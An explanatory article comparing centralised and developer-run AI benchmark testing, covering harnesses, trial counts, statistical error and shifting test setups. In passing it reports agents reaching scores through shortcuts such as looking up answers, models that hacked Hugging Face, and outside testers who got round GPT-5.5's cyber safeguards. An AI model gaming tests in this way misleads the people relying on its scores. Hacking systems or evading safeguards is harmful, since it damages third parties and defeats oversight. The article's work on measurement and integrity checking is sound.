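# Centralised and self-reported evaluation of AI systems on shared benchmarks

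## How a benchmark score is made and who can run the test

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It is a shared benchmark when several organisations use it to compare AI systems. Companies quote the scores when they release a model, and researchers, customers and officials use them to judge what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving.

Often a model's developer runs the test and publishes the result, which is called a self-reported score. Other scores come from a central evaluator, an outside body that tests many developers' models and publishes the results. People who work on benchmarks disagree about which kind of score deserves more trust, and whether some mixture would be better. Part of the disagreement is about motives and money, but much of it arises because whoever runs the test has to settle many details that the benchmark leaves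 open.

### One coding task from start to finish

SWE-bench is among the best-known tests of programming ability. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) built it from issues (bug reports or feature requests) that programmers on 12 popular open-source Python projects had already resolved. From about 90,000 proposed code changes, they kept 2,294 that resolved an issue and made at least one failing test pass. OpenAI later released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaner set of 500 tasks. Professional developers vetted it, with three annotations for each task, according to *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025).

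The harness is the program that runs the test. It sends tasks to the system, records what the system does and scores the result. For each task it needs an execution environment, which is a container or virtual machine that holds the project's code as it stood before the fix. On SWE-bench that code averages 438,000 lines. The environment also has limits on memory, processor use and time, which differ between benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 (August 2026), which tests command-line work, sets the same eight-hour limit for every task.

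The model then receives the issue text, which averages 195 words. In the 2023 experiments, a search program picked out some of the project's files, and the model had to read them and write its fix in one attempt. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. Current systems put a scaffold around the model, software that gives it tools and instructions and so makes it an agent. The agent can open files, run commands, try an edit, read the error message and try again. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this layer an "agent harness", so "harness" alone can mean two different programs. It also points out that testing an agent tests the scaffold and the model together.

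The model usually runs on the servers of an inference provider, which may be the developer or another company that hosts the model. The scaffold sends the provider a new request at every step.

When the agent stops, it leaves a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The harness applies the patch to the code and runs tests that the agent has not seen. At least one of these tests failed before the programmers' original fix and passed after it. A median of 51 other tests check that the rest of the program still works. The agent gets credit only if every test passes. Its patch can differ from the original fix, which changed 33 lines on average.

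The same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so testers commonly run several attempts, called trials, and average the results. A task that the agent solves in four out of five trials adds 0.8 to the total, and an 80% score on SWE-bench Verified means that the agent solved 400 of the 500 tasks in an average run. Testers can instead count a task as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one trial, or only if it succeeds in all of them. An agent that solves a task 75% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three trials and a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. Anthropic argues that the first rule is useful where one working answer is enough, and the second where customers need the agent to be reliable.

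Even a multiple-choice test can be run in many ways. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks itself, compared four programs that people use to run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Each program worded its prompt differently, and their default temperatures, which control how random the model's output is, ranged from 0 to 1. For a coding benchmark, testers also choose the scaffold, the execution environment and the number of trials. Readers can't learn any of these settings from the benchmark's name next to a score.

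### Three ways to organise the testing

Under the first arrangement, a central evaluator makes these choices for every model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, currently does this with its own Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one number. Its November 2026 results page, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, gives Anthropic's newest model a score of 65, the highest of 74 models. The median for comparable models is 40.

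In the second arrangement, each developer runs the test itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the technical document released with those models in September, is an example. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house and, unless it noted otherwise, averaged the capability scores over five trials. For rivals' models, it generally used figures from their developers' publications or public leaderboards. A single row of the summary table can therefore contain scores from different testers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic ran its models with its own scaffold, Claude Code, while the score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came from the public leaderboard, where that model used OpenAI's scaffold, Codex CLI.

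In the third arrangement, developers run the test under common rules and someone else checks what they did. Terminal-Bench 2.1 takes entries this way. Harbor is the software that runs the benchmark, and its instructions, *Submit to a leaderboard*, call for at least five trials per task on the same version of the dataset, with no changes to the time or resource limits. Submitters may also have to provide a step-by-step record of every trial that passed. Software checks the files first, a language model then analyses the records, and administrators decide whether to publish. The submitted runs become public, so outsiders can examine them too.

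The records matter because an agent can take a shortcut, getting a task marked as solved without doing the work the task is meant to test. For example, it might find the solution on the internet. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* set a score of zero for any trial in which this happens.

Chip makers and cloud providers follow a similar routine for MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Google (2026) published ten results in the November training round. The rules can be very specific. In one test, MLCommons (2026), the body behind MLPerf, lets submitters speed up a model with a small add-on that guesses several words ahead, but forbids them to retrain the add-on. Because MLPerf measures speed, its rules do not carry over directly to tests of what a model can do.

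The three arrangements mix in practice. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard also has a label for results that a member of the benchmark's team ran and verified. Anthropic's system card includes some scores that outside companies measured.

### How self-reporting became normal

Central testing came first. In 1987 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set its first benchmark for speech recognition. The most advanced AI of the day did no better on it than simple statistical methods, as Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts. DARPA's approach became known as the Common Task Framework. Everyone could build systems with the same data, but the systems were scored on data their builders had not seen. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) attributes the method's spread to DARPA's authority and money, which let it impose a norm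 on the field.

Hidden test data soon became public. A speech dataset called TIMIT was released on CD-ROM in December 1988 with its test portion included, and researchers who had objected to two outside tests a year were soon scoring their own systems every hour. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes the general pattern in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. He writes that machine-learning researchers put test sets on the internet, although statistical theory called for keeping them secret. This let researchers measure progress quickly and cheaply, but it also made contamination possible, where benchmark tasks or answers appear in a model's training data.

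Language model developers inherited the practice of scoring their own systems on open test sets, and a table of benchmark results is now a standard part of a release. In June 2026, Anthropic published one comparing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with other leading models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observes that such tables show the highest number in bold, usually without a test of whether the lead is due to chance.

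Researchers at Stanford responded in 2022 with HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which ran the same tests on models from many developers under the same conditions. HELM tested models that answer a prompt with text. Agents are harder to test because they work for a long time with many tools. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues built a common harness for agents in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) and used it to run nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI now test models centrally as a continuing service and publish results as new models appear.

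### What chance alone does to a score

All three arrangements produce a number with some luck in it. Suppose that the tasks in a benchmark are a random draw from a much larger pool of similar tasks. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on the draw and the score on the whole pool. Where each task counts as either solved or failed, Miller gives it as

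SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

with p for the score as a fraction and n for the number of tasks.

A score of 80% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 76.5% to 83.5%. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score of 85% has a larger standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198) = 0.025, or 2.5 points, and its interval runs from 80% to 90%.

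The difference between two scores is less certain than either score, because both contain error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. If one model scores 82% on the 500 tasks and another scores 80%, the standard error of the two-point lead is 2.5 points, and its 95% interval runs from −2.9 to +6.9 points. The lower-scoring model may well be the better one. With scores of 87% and 85% on 198 questions, the standard error is 3.5 points, so the lead is even weaker evidence of a real difference. At scores around 80%, the benchmark would need roughly 3,000 tasks for the 95% interval of a two-point lead to exclude zero.

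Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on GPQA Diamond with one of OpenAI's open models. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the benchmark has so few questions that the differences were not statistically significant.

The same tasks tend to be hard for different models, so a tester who compares two models task by task can cancel out some of the luck in which tasks were drawn. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever it is possible. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the two-point lead on 500 tasks falls from 2.5 to about 1.8 points. The lead is still not significant, but a lead of 3.5 points now would be. The method requires both models' results on every task, which a central evaluator has, but someone comparing two developers' announcements usually has only the total scores.

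The simple formula can also make a score look more certain than it is. Many reading tests have several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage is likely to miss more than one of them. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one such test, DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34. The tasks in SWE-bench come from only 12 projects, so 1.8 points may be too low as well. The formula also accounts only for chance, but a tighter memory limit or a faulty test can shift a score however many tasks there are.

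Running more trials per task averages out the model's own inconsistency but doesn't reduce the error from the choice of tasks. In an example from Miller, where tasks are spread evenly from impossible to certain, two trials per task cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third compared with one, four halve it, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds. For the same reason, Miller warns against treating repeated answers to one question as answers to separate questions.

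The September system card shows how much the standard error depends on the choice of n. On the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 52.3%, each over 15 trials per task, or 990 in total. Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for every model it ran. For Fable 5.1, the formula yields 1.6 points if n is the 990 trials and 6.1 points if n is the 66 tasks. Even with the smaller error, the 3.5-point lead is less than the 4.4 points an unpaired comparison would need for statistical significance. The smaller error is a reasonable guide to how far the score might move if Anthropic ran the same 66 tasks again. Estimating how Fable 5.1 would do on other tasks of the same kind requires a larger error, possibly as large as 6 points, because repeating a task adds no new tasks to the sample.

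## The case for having one body run the tests

People who want central testing worry more about developers repeatedly changing how they run a test than about luck, which affects every score whoever runs it. A proposal from May 2026 makes the case in detail. Its author had written OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified, and realised while working on it how differently companies had produced the scores that people were quoting side by side.

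The author argues that few people read the methods in a system card. Most compare the new score with the last one and draw conclusions about how fast AI is progressing. If the test setup changed between the two, it may account for part of the difference, and readers can't tell how much. Companies also rely on such scores when they decide whether a model is safe to release. The author proposes having someone other than the companies being evaluated run the tests, as other high-stakes industries do.

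This argument holds even if nobody cheats. The author describes the weeks before a launch as intense and sometimes chaotic. A team might plan ten trials and lose three to infrastructure problems. Everyone else is ready to launch, so the team reports the average of five trials.

### What changed between releases

Most of the author's examples come from SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks, with a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4, it ran all 500 tasks, dropped the planning tool and turned off reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. It averaged Claude Opus 4.5's score over 5 trials. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged over 25 trials, then went back to 5 for Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos. OpenAI was more consistent. It has used the same 477 tasks since o3-mini, and averaged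 over 4 trials whenever it described its method. Google gave few details for Gemini 2.5, but for Gemini 3 it reported its tools and said it averaged over 10 trials.

OpenAI changed its scoring method more on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. It scored its o1 model by majority vote, taking the model's most common answer from 64 attempts at each question. For o3 it cut the attempts to 8, and by GPT-5 it seems to have stopped using majority votes.

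The companies' own documents support most of this record. *Introducing Claude 4* confirms that Anthropic dropped the planning tool and restored the missing tasks. It also says that Anthropic reported whichever score was higher, with or without reasoning. The system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 confirm the move from 5 trials to 25. The author writes that OpenAI added tools to AIME for GPT-5, but omits that the main result in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) was 94.6% without tools. OpenAI also warned in a footnote against comparing scores achieved with tools to those of models that had none.

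Some of these changes hardly matter, so the author is too strict in saying that only two of the five SWE-bench Verified scores in the Opus 4.6 system card, those for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, are comparable. Averaging over 25 trials instead of 5 makes a score steadier but doesn't tend to raise or lower it. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 with and without reasoning, and it scored 80.6% with it and 80.9% without. Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, so the two models tie under either setting.

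Other choices affect scores much more. Claude Opus 4 scored 72.5% on SWE-bench Verified in the ordinary way, and 79.4% when Anthropic had it make several attempts at each task, threw out those that broke existing tests and let another model choose among the rest. When Anthropic rewrote the instructions for the model that grades the answers on a web-search benchmark, GPT-5's score rose from 70.1% to 72.9%, although its answers were the same.

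The settings used in a test can change which model looks better. On MCP-Atlas, a test of how well models use software tools, Anthropic measured Opus 4.6 at 59.5% with maximum reasoning effort and 62.7% with the next level down. Opus 4.5 had scored 62.3%, so the new model looked worse at the first setting and slightly better at the second. Anthropic put the lower score in its summary table to avoid cherry-picking. That is a stricter rule than the one it followed for Claude 4, and readers comparing the two announcements would have to notice the change. An outside body could set one rule for every company before seeing any results, and I think this is the best argument for having one.

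### How the proposed procedure works

At least a week before release, a developer would give the evaluator access to a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) through an API, which lets software send requests to the model. The developer would also name the benchmarks it wanted, and the evaluator would run each one using the same setup for every company. If the developer believed its model worked better with particular tools or scaffolds, the evaluator would also run the benchmarks with those and report both scores.

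Anthropic's tests of a rival model show why it is useful to test a model both with a shared scaffold and with its developer's own. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% with Terminus-2, a scaffold that works with any company's models, and 64.7% with OpenAI's Codex CLI. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% with Terminus-2, so it led by 7.9 points when both models used that scaffold and by 0.7 points when GPT-5.2-Codex used Codex CLI.

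The evaluator would commit in advance to publishing every result when a model launches, so a developer could not hold back a disappointing one. Publishing at launch matters because launch-day scores are the ones people repeat. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis do some of their testing after release, when the developer's own table is already circulating.

The author would rather have several specialised nonprofits, with mixed funding and no company on their boards, than a single evaluator. Developers could hand over their private tests to an evaluator, which would run them on rivals' models without revealing the questions. The author suggests that, until such bodies exist, companies agree on a shared method, rerun their current and retired models, and sign a joint report.

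Outside testers already run some of the tests that developers report. The Opus 4.6 system card includes results from the ARC Prize Foundation, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work. In Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash model evaluation* (2026), the scores on Toolathlon, an agent benchmark, come from the researchers who built the benchmark. But Google ran other tests itself, including SWE-Bench Pro, for which it used an internal version of its Antigravity scaffold, and it took some scores from public leaderboards.

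One weakness of the proposal is that developers would choose the benchmarks. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, collected the published scores of four leading models and found that their developers had no common set of tests. Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the four on SWE-bench Pro, at 79.2%, but Anthropic had published no score for it on three other coding benchmarks. An evaluator that ran only the tests developers requested would leave the same gaps. Artificial Analysis chooses the tests for its index itself, which avoids these gaps.

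### How rarely published scores are comparable

Before running their own tests, Kapoor and colleagues looked for earlier results for their nine models on their nine benchmarks. They found only two benchmarks on which anyone had used the same scaffold for four or more of the models. In the earlier results they list for TAU-bench Airline, a customer service simulation, Anthropic had added instructions to the prompt for its Claude models, while OpenAI had run o4-mini with no custom tools or prompts. The team behind the model GLM-4.5 had tested o4-mini and two other OpenAI models with an improved version of the program that simulates the customer. Putting these scores in one column would mix at least three setups.

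The search covered a particular group of models and ended in 2025. For two of the nine benchmarks, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard is the official leaderboard, so there may have been few earlier results to find.

Developers' release reports also support the case for central testing. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 8 of them, the developers reran the competing models under one setup, and in 22 they copied some or all of the competitors' scores from other reports. Only 8 of the 40 included any evaluation by a third party.

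These counts are not direct evidence about closed models such as Claude and GPT, and some of the reports, the earliest from 2020, predate today's central evaluators. Two AI models read the reports and a third settled their disagreements. Software confirmed that each quotation was in the report, but no human checked the readings. The two readers agreed well on these three questions, scoring 0.73 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Open-weight models should be the easiest to compare, since a developer can download a competitor's model and test it, but only one in five did.

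A company sometimes cannot rerun tests on a competitor's closed model. Anthropic had to use OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which came from a different scaffold and hosting environment, because the model was not publicly available. An evaluator with access to every company's models would not have this problem.

Agarwal and Jain found no independent scores for the models and benchmarks they surveyed in six of eight areas, including cybersecurity and image understanding. They call the index behind this finding exploratory and have applied it only once.

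Existing central evaluators say they use one setup to make scores comparable. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs every model with Terminus-2 and explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it wants a fair comparison. Vals AI gave models only a command line on SWE-bench Verified, so that the score would depend on the model and not on the software around it. Epoch AI provides other tools as well on the same benchmark and, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines. Scores from one evaluator can be compared with each other, but it isn't safe to compare one model's Vals AI score with another model's Epoch AI score. With several central evaluators, scores on a benchmark are comparable only if the evaluators share a method or divide the benchmarks between them.

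### Crash tests and company accounts

The proposal's main precedent is Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers at first attacked the tests as too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Testing is voluntary, but manufacturers take part because good ratings sell cars. Euro NCAP has changed its tests many times, and it tells buyers not to compare ratings from different periods.

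Crash testing has some advantages that AI testing lacks. Every car can hit the same barrier, but an AI tester has to decide which scaffold each model should use. A carmaker that designs for the test builds a car that protects people better in that kind of crash, whereas a developer that trains on a benchmark's answers raises its score without making the model more capable. A crash tester can also examine the same car that customers buy.

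The proposal calls for the checkpoint to be extremely similar to the released model, but acknowledges that this is difficult to verify. An evaluator can compare the files if the model is open-weight, but if it is closed, the evaluator sees only the answers that the developer's servers return.

Models can also change after release. Kapoor and colleagues found that some inference providers replaced a model with a different version under the same name without notice. OpenAI cautions in its GPT-5 system card that scores for older models still in service may differ slightly from those published at launch, because it tested their latest versions. Sometimes there is no single model to check. When GPT-5 came out, ChatGPT sent some questions to a fast model and others to a slower one that reasoned for longer. OpenAI ran its launch tests at high reasoning effort, which it described as the upper bound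 of what a user might experience.

An evaluator could repeat the test after release and compare the scores. Suppose that it runs 500 tasks five times each, before and after, and that the tasks are spread evenly from impossible to certain, as in Miller's example. The variance of a single trial around the model's own success rate on that task then averages 1/6. Because the tasks are the same both times, the choice of tasks adds no error, and the standard error of the difference is

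√( 2 × (1/6) / 2,500 ) = 0.012, or 1.2 points.

A gap of more than about 2.3 points would be evidence that something had changed. The retest would expose a much weaker or stronger substitute, but it could miss a small change, or a large one in a skill the benchmark doesn't measure. It would also double the number of runs.

AI developers also have an incentive to keep testing their own systems, because they already have impressive scores from those tests and, the author concedes, benefit from the ambiguity. The author hopes that the first company to accept outside testing could present itself as the transparent one, making its rivals' refusals more noticeable. This is open to doubt, since Anthropic and Google already publish a few outside results and still run many of the tests themselves. The author's stronger suggestion is that governments and large companies require outside tests before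 they sign big contracts.

Financial auditing, the other precedent, is backed by law. After the Great Depression exposed how misleading companies' accounts could be, the United States eventually established common accounting rules. In 2002, after more corporate scandals, it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee auditors. Public companies must be audited, and auditors can inspect their records, whereas the May 2026 proposal would let developers opt out and would give the evaluator only API access.

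Auditing is also a poor match for central testing, because a company prepares its own accounts under common rules and the auditor checks them against the underlying records. The nearest equivalent in AI is the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, with its checks on developers' own runs.

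## The case for developers running their own tests

AI developers test their own models because they need results all year, much as a company's managers need financial figures between audits. The main arguments for this practice appear in the developers' safety frameworks and system cards, and an OpenAI employee defended it in an online discussion in April 2026.

### Decisions that can't wait

In August 2026, a few days of internal tests changed how OpenAI handled Astra, a model it had not yet released. The tests showed large advances in programming and cybersecurity. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of ability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without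 human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and said that government agencies and AI safety organisations would also test the model.

Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. Its reasons included the evidence about Astra and an incident in which other OpenAI models had hacked the company Hugging Face.

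*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a May 2026 proposal for central testing, would give the evaluator a model at least a week before release. That may be enough time to publish results at launch, but developers have to decide how to train a model and how securely to store it well before then.

Astra's tests fell under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025 and which the company now plans to revise. For each dangerous ability, OpenAI decides in advance what score on an automated test would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It runs the tests on every frontier model it plans to release and sends the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for slower work, such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory trials. OpenAI can also apply the procedure to a checkpoint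 during development.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google also tests various checkpoints after post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. Staff look for a large gain since the last full assessment, partly by comparing scores on general benchmarks. Sending every checkpoint to an outside body would slow this down.

A company that relies on its own test scores has a reason to want them to be accurate. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI gave this reason for checking its benchmarks. It withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

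But a company can want accurate results and still keep them to itself. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) object that the public knows about recent hacking incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta only because the companies chose to disclose them. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, outside evaluations can add evidence, but OpenAI makes the final judgment. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports since April 2026. Companies' control over disclosure and final judgments is a good reason to let outsiders check internal tests, but not to stop developers from running them. The need for quick decisions doesn't justify a launch table either, because OpenAI could act on Astra's results without knowing how Claude or Gemini would have done.

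### Getting the best out of a model

The people who trained a model should also be good at elicitation, which means finding the settings, prompts and tools with which it performs best. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, shows how much these choices can affect scores. On BrowseComp, a test of finding facts on the web, the model did better with reasoning turned off. It scored 64.7% when it could use a million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and 74.0% when it could use ten million. When Anthropic had one copy of the model direct several others, the score rose to 82.1%. On a multilingual knowledge test, by contrast, turning on reasoning and setting effort to the maximum added about 7 points.

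OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated cyberattacks when the scaffold condensed the model's earlier work, so that it kept the important parts as the task went on. It also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which raised the limit in its own simulated attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens. This improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have underestimated what an attacker with more money could do. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* points out that developers can reserve hardware for a test, which outside evaluators can't easily do.

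A company with this expertise may not always use it. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do too little to elicit their models' abilities in tests of dangerous capabilities, and publish too little for outsiders to tell how much the tests miss. A high score on a coding benchmark helps sell a model, but a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities can delay its release. Google acknowledges that other people may put significantly more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than it puts into assessing the risk. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found provisions on elicitation in the safety policies of 7 companies and provisions on accountability in those of 12.

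Developers can also share what they know with outside evaluators. OpenAI now gives them specific advice on elicitation and asks them to run at least one baseline with Codex, its own scaffold. Outsiders can be skilled at elicitation too. Experts at the AI Security Institute used Codex to build a custom scaffold for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards, and found a method that got harmful answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

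OpenAI recommends using the strongest realistic setup to show that a model can do something. To show that one model beats another, it recommends fixing the tasks, scoring and budget, and using either one scaffold or a set of standard ones chosen in advance. The elicitation argument therefore supports developer testing for showing what a model can do, but not for comparing it with a rival's model, since a developer has little reason to work as hard on the rival's.

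Anthropic's results on DeepSearchQA, another web-research test, show the problem. Anthropic ran Claude with its own choice of tools and up to ten million tokens per question. Kaggle, a data science platform owned by Google, ran the GPT and Gemini models. The results are good evidence of what Claude can do with Anthropic's help, but the GPT and Gemini models might have scored higher if their own developers had set them up.

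### Versions and tests that outsiders don't get

Developers sometimes test versions of a model that they would not want to share. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" checkpoint that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI also uses versions that rarely refuse, because a refusal can hide what the model knows. A leak of such a version could do serious harm, so it is safer for fewer people to have access.

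Some tests are also confidential. Anthropic wrote roughly 50 finance tasks based on analysts' work, and its experts built life-science tests that it does not release. Keeping tasks off the internet helps prevent contamination, although readers must trust the company not to train on them.

Outside organisations, however, also have private tests and information. The ARC Prize Foundation measured Sonnet 4.6 on a private set of puzzles. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting, which gives governments an advantage over any AI company.

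Developers can also choose to give outsiders more access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September in partnership with their developers, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has let METR and another outside tester, Apollo Research, read its models' reasoning where they needed it to judge a result. Confidentiality is a good reason to limit who runs a test, and sometimes to keep it in-house. But a secret test is a poor basis for a public comparison with rivals, who can't check the questions or the scoring. Anthropic used its finance test only to compare Claude models with each other.

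### How developers police their own scores

A 2026 Hacker News thread, *How We Broke Top AI Agent Benchmarks*, discussed researchers who had obtained near-perfect scores on agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. When one participant wrote that AI companies want advertising copy and not legitimate benchmarks, an OpenAI employee posting as tedsanders replied that OpenAI blocks websites that hold answers, closes loopholes and reads the models' output to catch unexpected tricks. He wrote that OpenAI could report higher scores on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, without breaking the benchmarks' rules, if it stopped looking for such tricks.

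He cited the Sonnet 4.6 system card as evidence that other companies do the same, and the card supports him. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, Anthropic blocked certain websites and published the list. It then had another Claude model read every transcript and flag any in which Sonnet 4.6 might have found the answer on a page about the exam. Staff reviewed the flagged transcripts and marked the answers wrong in confirmed cases.

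In March, after the model's release, Anthropic improved its method for detecting cheating on BrowseComp and found nine more answers that the model had reached in an unintended way. It marked all nine as wrong, which lowered the model's score from 74.72% to 74.01%. It also slightly lowered its published scores for Opus 4.6. A company that cared only about marketing would probably not have made these corrections.

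Reading transcripts can catch a model looking up an answer during the test, but may not reveal that it memorised the answer in training. Anthropic warned that contamination may have inflated Sonnet 4.6's score of 95.6% on the 2025 AIME, but reported the score anyway.

Honest testers can also disagree about what counts as cheating, and their decision can greatly change the result. METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, measured by how long a person would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but this fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting successes that came from shortcuts. The OpenAI employee mentioned another unclear case, in which a model asks a useful clarifying question and the benchmark counts this as a failure. Telling the model not to ask questions could be a fair correction or an unfair advantage. If each company decides such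 cases for itself, their scores become harder to compare, even if every company is careful.

The employee also conceded that testing many versions of a model creates a bias that is hard to correct. Suppose that a developer has ten equally good checkpoints, runs each one five times on 500 tasks, and publishes the highest score. With tasks spread as in Miller's example, luck in the trials gives each score a standard error of

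√( (1/6) / 2,500 ) = 0.008, or 0.8 points.

The highest of ten scores lies about 1.5 standard errors above the average, so the published score would be about 1.3 points too high. With 100 checkpoints, it would be about 2 points too high.

Picking the highest score makes more sense in a safety test. For many of its tests of dangerous abilities, Anthropic reports whichever checkpoint of Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, so it is less likely to underestimate the risk. Its other results are generally for the released model.

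None of these safeguards lets readers check the result themselves. Another participant in the thread recalled misleading charts from the launch of GPT-5 and asked why anyone should trust the scores behind them. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) argue that the benchmarks companies highlight at launches serve market positioning more than measurement.

### Whether the fear of getting caught is enough

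Once a model is public, rivals, customers and central evaluators can rerun the test, so readers may not have to take the company's word for its scores. A company that inflated its score risks public embarrassment, and because a large developer publishes scores several times a year, a loss of trust would hurt later launches too. One participant in the thread trusted a number from OpenAI more than the same number from a couple of students announcing a record on Twitter. This is the best argument for publishing self-reported scores, and it works well for a released model on a public benchmark if the developer discloses its settings and a rerun is cheap.

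Several of those conditions often do not hold. Nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the August tests of Astra, because the company had not released it. Private tests are no easier to check, and Anthropic notes that nobody has independently validated its finance test. Sometimes outsiders cannot reproduce even a public test of a released model. Anthropic reported a score of about 65% for Sonnet 4.6 on a test of finding details in very long texts, but added that outsiders could not reproduce it because some problems exceeded the public API's limit. It also gave separate scores for the problems within the limit.

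When a developer omits its test settings or reports them inconsistently, an outsider who gets a different score can't tell whether the developer exaggerated or used another setup. The Sonnet 4.6 system card gives the number of trials on SWE-bench Verified as 25 in one place and 10 in another. The discrepancy probably made little difference to the average, but a similar one about tools or memory limits could matter more.

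Reruns can also be expensive. On Vending-Bench 2, where a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, one run cost an average of $265 with Sonnet 4.6 and $682 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's best single-agent run on BrowseComp allowed up to ten million tokens for each of 1,266 questions, so repeating it could take up to 12.7 billion tokens. Palazzolo adds in *Evaluating Models is Getting Even Harder* that testing models can take hours or days when they can work on a task for that long.

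Even a careful rerun would usually fail to detect small exaggerations. A developer could gain 1.3 points by picking the best of ten checkpoints, but a rerun of the same size would have to differ by 2.3 points to be evidence of a real difference. The threat of a rerun deters large exaggerations much better than small ones, but leading models are often only a point or two apart.

A successful rerun also does not show that two companies' scores are comparable. An outsider could exactly reproduce OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores on SWE-bench Verified, but part of the gap between the scores might still come from the 23 tasks that OpenAI left out.

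## The case for self-run tests under common rules and outside checks

Common rules can settle which tasks count before any developer runs a test. Each developer can then run the tests with its own hardware and expertise, as long as someone else checks that it followed the rules. Chip makers and cloud providers already work this way in MLPerf's speed tests.

### How MLPerf checks results

AIwire (2025) reported that 23 organisations submitted nearly 18,000 results to MLPerf's April 2025 round for running AI models. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* defines two divisions that companies can enter. In the closed division, everyone uses the same AI model, so the results compare only hardware and software. In the open division, companies may retrain the model or use a different one.

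As of May 2024, MLCommons' submission and review rules also required each company to hand over code that others could use to reproduce its result, a description of its system, the scripts that ran the test and the resulting logs. In tests of running a model, the logs had to come from a standard load generator, the program that sends requests to the system and times the answers. AMD has since published the commands for repeating one of its own results.

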